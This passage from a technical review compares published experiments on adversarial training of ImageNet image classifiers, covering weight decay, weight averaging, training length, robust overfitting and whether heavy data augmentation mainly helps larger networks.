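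The Swin-S baseline had no weight decay, and adding it alone might have produced some of the 6.2 points gained from RandAugment and MixUp. Liu and colleagues tested weight decay only after adding both augmentations, so their results cannot rule this out.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging also had less effect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of Swin-S from 55.4% to 55.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.9% to 76.6%. The robust accuracy gain is only 2 of 1,000 images, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though the true gain could be about a percentage point. Singh and colleagues report little to no effect on robustness but give no figures.

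On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points from weight averaging without extra data and 0.73 points with it. The averaged weights stayed near their best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the exact timing of early stopping mattered less. Extra data reduces robust overfitting, so the smaller gain suggests that averaging helps less when overfitting is weak, which could explain the ImageNet results.

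The CIFAR results of Rebuffi and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. Weight averaging helped far more with CutMix, which had stopped the late decline in robustness, than with pad and crop, which had not. Averaging can therefore be very useful even without robust overfitting.

A simpler explanation is that the weights barely change over the period being averaged. Liu and colleagues used an averaging factor of 0.9998, which mostly covers the last 5,000 updates, or two ImageNet epochs. If their cosine schedule ends at zero, the learning rate two epochs before the end of a 300-epoch run is about a ten-thousandth of its peak, so the average and the latest weights would be nearly identical.

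Singh and colleagues' averaging period is unclear because they give the factor as 0.9999 in one place, which corresponds to about eleven epochs, and 0.999 in others, which corresponds to about one. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged over about ten CIFAR epochs. A fair test on ImageNet would compare several averaging periods and include checkpoints saved while the learning rate is still high.

### What to retune when augmentation changes

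Weight decay is the setting most worth retuning. With heavy augmentation and clean initialization, 0.05 is a sensible starting point, and lower values are safer to try than higher ones. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, models lost at most 0.3 points when weight decay was reduced tenfold, but up to 20 when it was increased tenfold. With light augmentation and random starting weights, 0.5 is worth trying, but the PoolFormer collapse is a reason to watch the first epochs closely. There are no published results for light augmentation with clean initialization, so that combination needs its own sweep.

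Changing the batch size or learning rate also means reconsidering weight decay. Keeping the product of learning rate, weight decay and updates per epoch constant gives a reasonable first guess, which is best confirmed on the full dataset.

Label smoothing can stay at 0.1 with heavy augmentation, since tuning it is unlikely to justify another ImageNet run. With light augmentation, one run without label smoothing would be informative. Weight averaging needs only an extra copy of the weights, not a separate training run, so it is easy to test both the averaged and unaveraged weights and keep the better set. The averaging period should be set in epochs rather than by copying the decay factor used on CIFAR.

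A fair comparison of light and heavy augmentation needs a separate weight-decay sweep for each. Even testing two values for each, 0.05 and 0.5, would show whether an apparent benefit of augmentation depends on a poorly chosen weight decay.

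## What 300 epochs add and whether robust overfitting appears

Heavy augmentation makes training images harder to fit, so its value may depend on how long a network trains. When Singh and colleagues trained their four isotropic networks for 50 epochs, heavy augmentation changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. They suspected that these networks needed more time, and trained all six of their small networks again for 300 epochs.

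### From 50 to 300 epochs

The longer runs kept the clean initialization, the heavy augmentation and the two-step attack. They used a longer learning-rate schedule and were not continuations of the 50-epoch runs. The last two rows of the table show results for large networks, which Singh and colleagues trained for 50 and 250 epochs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, short → long | Robust accuracy, short → long | Change in robust accuracy |
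|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 71.0% → 72.4% | 46.5% → 48.6% | +2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 69.1% → 72.7% | 47.5% → 49.5% | +2.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 64.5% → 69.0% | 38.5% → 44.2% | +5.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 69.5% → 70.2% | 42.1% → 45.9% | +3.8 |
| ViT-S | 65.2% → 69.2% | 39.2% → 44.0% | +4.8 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 69.9% → 72.5% | 44.0% → 48.1% | +4.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 75.32% → 75.90% | 54.38% → 56.14% | +1.76 |
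| ViT-B with ConvStem | 74.38% → 76.30% | 52.58% → 54.66% | +2.08 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose with longer training for all eight networks. The smallest gain in robust accuracy was 1.76 points, or 88 of the 5,000 test images. That is about four standard errors if there were 500 images on which only one version of the network, either the one trained longer or the one trained less, withstood the attack. Longer training therefore helps on ImageNet, although Mo and colleagues found no benefit from it on CIFAR-10.

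The small isotropic networks gained at least about twice as much as ConvNeXt-T, narrowing the gap. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S was 8.0 points behind ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs and 4.4 points behind after 300. When both networks had a ConvStem, the gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T shrank from 3.5 points to 1.4.

Clean accuracy also recovered in the three isotropic networks that had lost it to heavy augmentation in the short runs. After 300 epochs, all three had higher clean accuracy than random cropping had given in 50 epochs. This is consistent with the networks having underfit the harder images in the short runs.

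For the isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S without a ConvStem, robust accuracy rose partly because the networks classified more images correctly and partly because the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack rose from 60% to 64%. For ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, this share fell slightly, from 69% to 68%, so its higher robust accuracy came entirely from classifying more images correctly.

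The extra epochs helped much less against attacks that the networks had not trained on. Accuracy under the ℓ1 attack rose only for the two ViTs with a ConvStem. It fell for five of the eight networks, by as much as 2.8 points for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points for those two ViTs and by 2.0 for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a ConvStem, but changed by less than a point for the other five. So some of what a network learns late in a long run seems specific to the attack used in training.

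### The cost in passes per image

Three hundred epochs cost six times as much as 50. The table gives the cost of different versions of ConvNeXt-T in passes per image.

| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, light recipe (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 110 | 1 | 220 | 44.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T (Singh and colleagues) | 50 | 2 | 150 | 46.5% |
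| With ConvStem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% |
| With ConvStem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% |
| With ConvStem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% |
| With ConvStem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

The last four rows use the same network, initialization and augmentation, so they show the effect of extra computation. Adding a second attack step raised the number of passes from 100 to 150 and gained 1.1 points, or 2.2 per 100 passes. Extra epochs then added 750 passes and gained 2.0 points, or 0.27 per 100. A third attack step added the final 300 passes and gained 0.7 points, or 0.23 per 100.

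Once the network trains against a two-step attack, training for more epochs and adding a third attack step improve robustness by about the same small amount. This comparison is rough, because 0.7 points is only 35 test images. For ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, a third step raised the number of images classified correctly under attack by only 7 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

The XCiT-S12 run took 19.5 hours for 220 passes. At that speed, 1,200 passes with about the same computation per image would take about 106 hours on the same hardware.

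Gains per doubling of training length make runs of different lengths easier to compare. Going from 150 to 900 passes is about 2.6 doublings, so ConvNeXt-T gained roughly 0.8 points per doubling, the small isotropic networks 1.5 to 2.2, and the two large networks 0.8 and 0.9. These are averages between two endpoints. Singh and colleagues did not train for 100 or 150 epochs, and most of the gain may already be present by then.

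A larger network is a better use of the same computation. Multiplying the passes by the operations that each network needs for one image gives a rough total:

| Network with ConvStem | Passes per image | Billions of operations per pass | Product | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 900 | 4.6 | 4,140 | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 150 | 8.8 | 1,320 | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 150 | 16.0 | 2,400 | 54.4% |

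ConvNeXt-B trained for 50 epochs was 4.9 points more robust than ConvNeXt-T trained for 300, and used less than 60% of the computation. It still used less when the ordinary training that prepared each ConvStem is included. Long schedules make most sense when the network has to stay small, for example to limit the computation needed to run it after training.

Clean initialization can also replace many passes of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained a standard ConvNeXt-B from random weights for 300 epochs with three attack steps, or 1,200 passes, and it scored 55.82% on the RobustBench images. Singh and colleagues started the same architecture from downloaded weights and reached 54.34% after 150 passes. The longer run used eight times as many passes and scored 1.5 points higher, though the two recipes also differed in weight decay and other settings.

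### Robust overfitting in a ResNet-50

More epochs help only while robustness on new images keeps rising. The most direct evidence that robustness can fall on ImageNet comes from Rice and colleagues, who continued training two adversarially trained ResNet-50s from a public library. One had been trained against the usual per-pixel limit of 4/255 and the other against an ℓ2 limit.

For the 4/255 network, accuracy against PGD fell from 37.3% at the best checkpoint to 14.5% at the end. The 37.3% may be partly due to luck, because the checkpoint was chosen by test accuracy, which varied a lot between epochs. But the network also ended 19 points below its starting accuracy of 33.6%, and that drop does not depend on the choice of checkpoint.

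The ℓ2 network's accuracy fell further, from 37.0% to 5.2%. According to the logs, the network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least 10 at 0.01. Its accuracy stayed about the same until Rice and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.001, then declined. Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 also set in after a drop in the learning rate, so the timing supports the same explanation.

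Other details fit overfitting less well. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, but the 4/255 ResNet-50 lost clean accuracy too, from 63.0% to an average of 49.5%. Over the last five epochs, the standard deviation was 14 points for clean accuracy and 9 points for robust accuracy. The curves were so noisy that Rice and colleagues plotted averages over ten epochs. Accuracy should not swing this much between epochs if the network is only memorizing its training images, so unstable training probably accounts for part of the decline.

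The result is also hard to translate into a number of epochs. No logs remain for the 4/255 network, so its earlier schedule is unknown. The continuation held the learning rate at 0.001, whereas a cosine schedule keeps lowering it.

The experiment shows that a severe late decline can occur even with 1.28 million training images. The library's settings apparently included only light augmentation, and the network was an older convolutional one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ConvNeXt or a transformer declines in the same way under heavy augmentation.

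### What checkpoint selection can hide

The published results for those networks cannot show whether robust overfitting appears, because Debenedetti et al. and Singh et al. both tested the best checkpoint rather than the last.

The gains in the first table show that the longer runs produced a better checkpoint, but not that robustness was still rising when they ended. If a 300-epoch run had peaked at 49.5% in epoch 220 and fallen to 45% by the end, the published figure would still be 49.5%, and longer training would still appear to have gained 2 points over a 50-epoch run. Singh and colleagues report neither the epoch of the chosen checkpoint nor the accuracy of the last one.

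The way they chose checkpoints may indicate a plateau. For the medium and large networks, they switched from one-step to ten-step APGD because several checkpoints had nearly the same accuracy under the one-step attack. A sharp peak followed by a steep fall would have made the choice easier. However, a weak attack can miss a loss of robustness that a stronger one would detect.

Published learning curves give little evidence about whether robust overfitting appears. Debenedetti and colleagues plot FGSM accuracy on training and validation images for three sizes of XCiT, but these runs lasted only 110 epochs and FGSM is the weakest of the attacks. Liu and colleagues plot accuracy under ten-step PGD for Swin-B and ViT-B with different starting weights. They discuss how quickly each network learns and mention no late decline in accuracy, but they do not say whether their final results come from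 the best or the last checkpoint.

In their weight decay tests on Swin-S, which also trained for 300 epochs, robust accuracy fell slightly as the decay increased. This is weak evidence against severe overfitting, because stronger decay should help a network that is overfitting badly.

Robust overfitting therefore looks like a real risk on ImageNet with light augmentation, but the risk is unproven with heavy augmentation. Selecting checkpoints guards against it in both cases and takes little computation, since testing 4,000 held-out images with a one-step attack takes about 0.2% of the computation of a training epoch with two attack steps. Anyone running a long schedule could also report results for the last checkpoint, including its robust accuracy on training images, with almost no extra computation. A fall in robust accuracy on the test images together with a rise on the training images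 would identify robust overfitting, while a fall on both would point to instability.

### When overfitting does no harm in theory

A network can also fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen in adversarial training of a very simple transformer.

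Their data have two classes. Each image consists of a few patches, one of which contains a fixed signal μ that depends on the class, while the others contain random noise. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Two quantities decide the outcome, the number of training images N and the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and d the number of values in a patch. If N·SNR² is large enough and the attacker's limit τ is well below the strength of the signal, training brings the loss on attacked training images close to zero. The error on attacked test images is then at most

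$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)^2\right)$$

with C a constant. The bound gets worse as τ grows. With a somewhat larger τ, the attention weights hardly move from their uniform starting values and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which needs more data or a clearer signal. Once τ reaches the strength of the signal, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

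The theorem shows that a near-perfect fit to attacked images does not have to reduce robustness on new ones. It cannot be used to predict results on ImageNet, because its assumptions are far from met there. One of them is that d, the number of values in a patch, is larger than N², where N is the number of training images. In their experiments on artificial data, Zhang and colleagues used at most 22 training images and patches with 1,024 values, consistent with this requirement. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so N² is about 1.6 trillion, while a 16-by-16 color patch has 768 values.

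The other experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with added noise, and training continued until the loss fell below 0.01. Heavy augmentation makes such a low loss impossible on ImageNet, because mixed and smoothed labels keep the loss on many examples above 1.

Zhang and colleagues also note that augmenting images with noise creates new training examples but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Since the condition involves N·SNR², halving the SNR would require four times as many examples to compensate. MixUp and RandAugment may involve a similar trade-off between variety and clarity, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and altered copies of a photograph are not independent examples.

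### Length or augmentation

Singh and colleagues' experiments show that isotropic networks trained with heavy augmentation benefit from longer training. They conclude something slightly different, that these networks require longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. But they did not train any network for 300 epochs with basic or light augmentation, so the longer runs have no baseline.

After 50 epochs, ViT-S with a ConvStem reached 43.6% robust accuracy with light augmentation and 44.0% with heavy. After 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, it reached 48.1%. If light augmentation had also gained 4 points from the extra epochs, the choice of augmentation would still make almost no difference. But heavy augmentation would be worth 3 points in a long run if the network had started to overfit with light augmentation and stopped at 45%. That would resemble what Rebuffi and colleagues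 saw on CIFAR-10, where CutMix kept robust accuracy rising to the end of a long schedule. Two more 900-pass runs with light augmentation, one for this network and one for ConvNeXt-T, would show whether the choice of augmentation matters in long training.

The closest available substitute is the pair of Swin-B networks that Singh and colleagues tested. One comes from EasyRobust, a library Mao and colleagues released in 2022, and the other from Liu and colleagues.

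| | EasyRobust Swin-B | Swin-B of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Light, plus color noise | RandAugment, MixUp, Random Erasing, color jitter |
| Attack steps | 3 | 3 |
| Epochs | 90 or 300 | 300 |
| Passes per image | 360 or 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Clean accuracy | 74.76% | 76.16% |
| Robust accuracy | 48.10% | 56.16% |

The two papers that describe the EasyRobust network give different training lengths for it. Singh and colleagues list 90 epochs for it and for three other networks from the library, without giving a source. Debenedetti and colleagues write that all the library's models trained for 300 epochs, and that they had discussed the training parameters with its developers by e-mail. The figure of 300 is therefore better supported, but the conflict is unresolved. The papers also report slightly different robust accuracies, 48.10% and 47.42%, which could come from different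 test procedures or different versions of the weights.

If the network trained for 300 epochs, both had the same number of passes, and training length cannot explain any of the 8-point difference. It would also mean that a network with 88 million parameters, trained for 1,200 passes with light augmentation, ended up less robust than ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, which has a third as many parameters and reached 49.5% after 900 passes with heavy augmentation. If Mao and colleagues released the last checkpoint, a late decline in robustness could be part of the reason.

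If this Swin-B trained for 90 epochs, the other Swin-B had 1.7 more doublings of training. At 0.8 to 0.9 points per doubling, the rate for the two large networks above, the extra training would add about 1.5 points and leave more than 6 unexplained. Training length may matter more for Swin-B, because those two networks started from clean initialization, which provides some of the benefit of a long schedule. But it would have to matter about five times as much to explain the whole difference.

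The two Swin-B networks also differed in label smoothing, weight averaging and possibly weight decay. On Swin-S, label smoothing and weight averaging had little effect, while RandAugment and MixUp added 6.2 points with training fixed at 300 epochs. Augmentation is therefore the most likely source of most of the difference between the Swin-B networks, whichever epoch count is correct.

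## Whether heavy augmentation helps mainly large models

Network size could also explain the conflicting results. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million parameters, on heavily augmented images and set a record for robust accuracy on ImageNet. They concluded that large models still benefit from strong augmentation in adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended light augmentation after comparing it with heavy augmentation on networks with 3 to 29 million parameters.

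### The capacity argument

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can learn, which its parameter count roughly measures. Resisting attacks already takes up much of a small network's capacity, so it may be able to fit heavily augmented images only by fitting the original photographs less well. A large network may have spare capacity that it would otherwise use to memorize the photographs.

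The trade-off is easier to see if test accuracy is split into two parts:

$$R_{\text{test}}=R_{\text{train}}-G$$

Robust accuracy here is measured on unmixed photographs. Heavy augmentation usually lowers both robust accuracy on training images and the gap between training and test accuracy, so it helps only if the gap falls by more. Suppose a small network has 45% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images. Closing the gap completely could gain only 2 points, minus any drop in training accuracy. A large network with 75% and 50% has a gap of 25 points, so it could lose 7 points of training accuracy and still improve on test images if the gap shrank by more than 7 points.

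If this is right, heavy augmentation hurts networks below a certain size and helps larger ones. That size should be larger for bigger datasets, which are harder to memorize, and for larger perturbation radii. It should be smaller for longer training.

The most direct evidence comes from CIFAR-10 experiments by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in which CutMix helped their largest network more than smaller ones, both with and without extra images. This fits the argument, but the difference between small and large networks was less than 2 points in both cases, far smaller than the differences among the ImageNet results.

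### ViT-B with heavy augmentation

Rebuffi and colleagues started ViT-B from random weights and used a recipe designed for ordinary training:

- **Augmentation:** random crops, MixUp, CutMix, and RandAugment with N = 2, M = 9 and a probability of 0.5. They do not list Random Erasing.
- **Regularization:** label smoothing of 0.1, stochastic depth of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.3, and weight averaging with a factor of 0.9999.
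- **Schedule:** 300 epochs with AdamW in batches of 4,096 images. The learning rate rose for 20 epochs and then fell along a cosine curve.
- **Attack:** two PGD steps of 2.5/255 each, within a radius of 4/255.

The network reached 76.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% robust accuracy against AutoAttack combined with another strong attack. Singh and colleagues list it at 76.62% and 53.50%, probably because they used figures for the RobustBench images. The previous record for robust accuracy was 47.60%, set by XCiT-L12, a model with 104 million parameters trained with light augmentation.

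The conclusion about large models is based on that comparison, which is weak. XCiT-L12 has a different architecture from ViT-B and trained for 330 passes per image rather than 900. Rebuffi and colleagues did not train ViT-B with light augmentation, so they could not measure how much the heavy augmentation contributed.

Other groups' versions of ViT-B give a somewhat better comparison. Judging by Debenedetti and colleagues' description, one version, from the EasyRobust library, was trained with light augmentation plus color noise.

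| ViT-B trained by | Augmentation | Starting weights | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyRobust | Light, plus color noise | Not stated | 360 or 1,200 | 70.42% | 43.02% |
| Liu and colleagues | Heavy | Random | 1,200 | 74.7% | 49.7% (1,000 images) |
| Singh and colleagues | Heavy | Clean | 150 | 73.32% | 50.02% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Heavy | Random | 900 | 76.62% | 53.50% |

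All three heavily augmented networks were at least 6 points more robust than the lightly augmented one. Extra adversarial training does not explain this, because the version with clean initialization had the fewest passes. Heavy augmentation therefore probably helps ViT-B. But the heavily augmented networks also differ from each other by almost 4 points, so the other settings also matter a good deal.

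A similar comparison favors heavy augmentation for the much smaller ViT-S. ViT-S trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation was about 6 points more robust than DeiT-S trained with the light recipe, though the light run was much shorter. If comparisons this loose are enough to show a benefit for the large transformer, they also suggest one for the small transformer.

### Did size prevent a collapse?

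ViT-B trained from random weights without collapsing, unlike several smaller networks. Its size may have helped, but so may its learning rate schedule. The warm-up lasted twice as many epochs as in the light recipe. If Rebuffi and colleagues scaled the learning rate from the usual reference batch of 256 images, it peaked at 0.0016, which is equivalent to 0.0002 for a batch of 512. The light recipe used 0.0005 for that batch size.

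A ResNet-50, which has only 25 million parameters, was also trained with nearly the same recipe, on clean and attacked images together. Its robust accuracy stayed above 34% when it had separate normalization parameters for clean and attacked images, but fell to almost zero by the end of training when it shared all its parameters between them. ViT-B, which is more than three times as large, also lost all its robustness when it shared every parameter. In these experiments, whether a network shared all its parameters between clean and attacked images affected its robustness more than its size did.

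The number of attack steps used in training could also determine whether it worked. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B on both clean and adversarial images, with a separate classification token (an extra input vector with only 768 parameters) for each. Training with two attack steps gave 49.87% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD, and five gave 50.27%. With either of two one-step attacks, robust accuracy was zero. They attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

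XCiT-S12 was also trained from random weights on heavily augmented images against a one-step attack, and its robustness was poor. The ViT-B result shows that a larger network can do even worse with that combination. However, Wang trained a ViT-B successfully under similar conditions, with 200 epochs on 112 by 112 pixel images and then a brief phase at full resolution, using RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. With one attack step in both phases, the model reached 75.0% clean accuracy and 50.6% accuracy against 20-step PGD. With three steps in the second phase, clean accuracy fell to 73.0% and accuracy against PGD rose to 52.5%.

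Under attack, this ViT-B kept the correct label for about two thirds of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 41% for XCiT-S12. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since ViT-B faced 20-step PGD, which is weaker than the AutoAttack used on XCiT-S12. The rest could come from ViT-B's size, its longer training or its architecture. Heavy augmentation can therefore work in a large network trained from random weights with a one-step attack, but size does not guarantee that it will.

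### Effect by parameter count

The next table orders the measured effects of heavy augmentation by network size. The figures for XCiT-N12 come from the 100-class subset.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Starting weights | Compared with | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-N12 | 3 | Random | Light | −3.84 |
| ViT-S | 22 | Clean | Basic | +0.1 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 22 | Clean | Basic | −0.4 |
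| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 | Random | Light, with ε warm-up | −0.64 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 23 | Clean | Light | +0.4 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | Random | Light | −9.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 29 | Clean | Light | +2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | Clean | Basic | +4.9 |
| Swin-S | 47 | Random | No RandAugment or MixUp | +6.2 |

The effects for networks of 22 to 29 million parameters, including XCiT-S12, range from −9.42 to +4.9. Parameter count cannot explain a 14-point difference among networks this similar in size. The results would look like a trend only if XCiT-S12 were left out, going from a loss at 3 million parameters to almost no effect at 22 million and a clear gain at 47 million.

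Computation per image also does not explain why, in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T gained from heavy augmentation and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S did not. ConvNeXt-T has 28% more parameters but needs only 4% more computation (4.47 billion operations compared with 4.29 billion). An isotropic network could still have less effective capacity than its parameter count suggests, but that explanation would be about architecture as much as size.

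The two XCiT networks provide little evidence for or against the capacity argument. The larger one, XCiT-S12, lost more, which seems to contradict the argument, but the two were about equally large relative to their datasets. XCiT-N12 trained on about a tenth as many images, so it had roughly 23 parameters per training image, compared with 20 for XCiT-S12.

Mo and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. RandAugment made their ViT-B less robust, although the model had about 1,700 parameters for every CIFAR-10 training image. Some distortions can evidently be too difficult even for a large network, at least in a 40-epoch run at 8/255.

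### Does robustness grow faster with size under heavy augmentation?

If heavy augmentation helps mainly large networks, making a network larger should improve robustness more with heavy augmentation than with light. Two pairs of Swin transformers allow a rough test. The pair from EasyRobust was trained with light augmentation, and Debenedetti and colleagues report its results. Liu and colleagues trained the other pair with heavy augmentation.

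| Augmentation | Swin-S | Swin-B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, plus color noise | 46.76% | 47.42% | +0.66 |
| Heavy | 55.6% | 57.3% | +1.7 |
| Difference | 8.8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

The heavily augmented networks were ahead by similar amounts at both sizes. Their lead was 1.0 point larger for Swin-B, which fits the capacity argument, but that difference is too small to mean much when the heavily augmented pair was scored on only 1,000 images. Swin-B also has less than twice as many parameters as Swin-S, so a gradual effect of size would be hard to see.

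Other pairs cover a roughly fourfold increase in parameters.

| Networks | Augmentation | Epochs | Robust accuracy, small → large | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 → XCiT-L12 | Light | 110 | 41.8% → 47.6% | +5.8 |
| ViT-S → ViT-B (Liu and colleagues) | Heavy | 300 | 43.7% → 49.7% | +6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S → ConvNeXt-L | Heavy | 300 | 54.3% → 60.1% | +5.8 |
| Swin-S → Swin-L | Heavy | 300 | 55.6% → 62.3% | +6.7 |
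| ViT-S → ViT-B, both with ConvStem | Heavy | 300 and 250 | 48.1% → 54.7% | +6.6 |
| ViT-S → ViT-B, both with ConvStem | Heavy | 50 | 44.0% → 52.6% | +8.6 |
| ViT-S → ViT-B (Singh and colleagues) | Heavy | 50 | 39.2% → 50.0% | +10.8 |

In the long runs with heavy augmentation, quadrupling model size gained 5.8 to 6.7 points, hardly more than scaling up XCiT gained with light augmentation. However, some of the XCiT gain may come from a second attack step, which only XCiT-L12 used in training. When both XCiT models trained with one step, the gain was 2.0 points.

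Size mattered more in the 50-epoch runs. The larger transformers may learn difficult images in fewer epochs, in which case a small network could partly make up for its size by training longer. The large gains that small isotropic networks made between 50 and 300 epochs are consistent with this. But no pair of small and large networks trained for 50 epochs with light augmentation is available for comparison, so size could matter more in short runs regardless of augmentation.

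### Augmentation in the largest models

AdvXL, the method that Wang used to train networks of up to 1 billion parameters, combined RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix with weight decay and stochastic depth on ImageNet-1k and the larger ImageNet-21k. Its settings, like those of Rebuffi and colleagues, closely follow a 2022 paper on masked autoencoders. Wang tested image size, attack strength and the final full-resolution phase separately, but not augmentation.

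The results still suggest that large networks need more data than ImageNet-1k provides. The table gives accuracy against 20-step PGD for ViT-L and the larger ViT-H. The ImageNet-21k runs also used ImageNet-1k.

| Training data | Images processed at low resolution | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 56.1% | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 58.3% | 60.5% |

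On ImageNet-1k, ViT-H was only 0.2 points better than ViT-L, although it took more than three times the computation and trained with an extra attack step in the first phase. With ImageNet-21k and a longer schedule, ViT-H led by 2.2 points. ViT-L also gained 1.4 points from the larger dataset without extra training. Wang reports that training ViT-L for longer on ImageNet-1k brought diminishing gains.

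This supports one half of the capacity argument, that large networks can fit more data than ImageNet-1k contains. Heavy augmentation should help most in that case. But these networks were already trained with heavy augmentation and still gained from new photographs, so distorting and mixing the same 1.28 million images is evidently not a full substitute for more data.

Memorization should be much less of a problem for the record model, ViT-g, which processed 5.12 billion images in its first phase. These came from a dataset of about 1.3 billion, so it saw each image about four times on average, compared with about 200 times for a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1k. ViT-g reached 71.0% robust accuracy, but Wang does not spell out the augmentation for this dataset and refers instead to an earlier recipe for training on images and captions. The result therefore does not show whether a model of that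 size needs heavy augmentation.

### An experiment that would separate size from augmentation

None of these groups reports training several sizes of one architecture on ImageNet with both light and heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues did much of that experiment. They trained three sizes of ConvNeXt and three of ViT for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, clean initialization and a ConvStem, but they trained only the smallest of each with light augmentation.

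| Network with ConvStem | Light | Heavy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 45.3% | 47.5% | +2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Missing | 52.4% | ? |
| ConvNeXt-B | Missing | 54.4% | ? |
| ViT-S | 43.6% | 44.0% | +0.4 |
| ViT-M | Missing | 48.8% | ? |
| ViT-B | Missing | 52.6% | ? |

Four runs of 150 epochs each would fill the gaps, and together they would take less than twice the computation of the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T run. If the capacity argument is right, the difference heavy augmentation makes should grow with model size in both families. If it stays near 2 points for ConvNeXt and near zero for ViT, architecture matters more than size. If it grows only for ViT, that would suggest that size helps mainly by making isotropic networks easier to train.

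These runs would all start from clean initialization, so they could not explain the loss of 9.42 points for XCiT-S12. The most useful additional experiment for explaining it would be to train XCiT-M12 and XCiT-L12 from random weights with heavy augmentation, keeping the other settings of their light-recipe runs. If the loss shrank as XCiT grew, that would suggest limited capacity was the cause, whereas the architecture or the training procedure would be more likely if it stayed the same.
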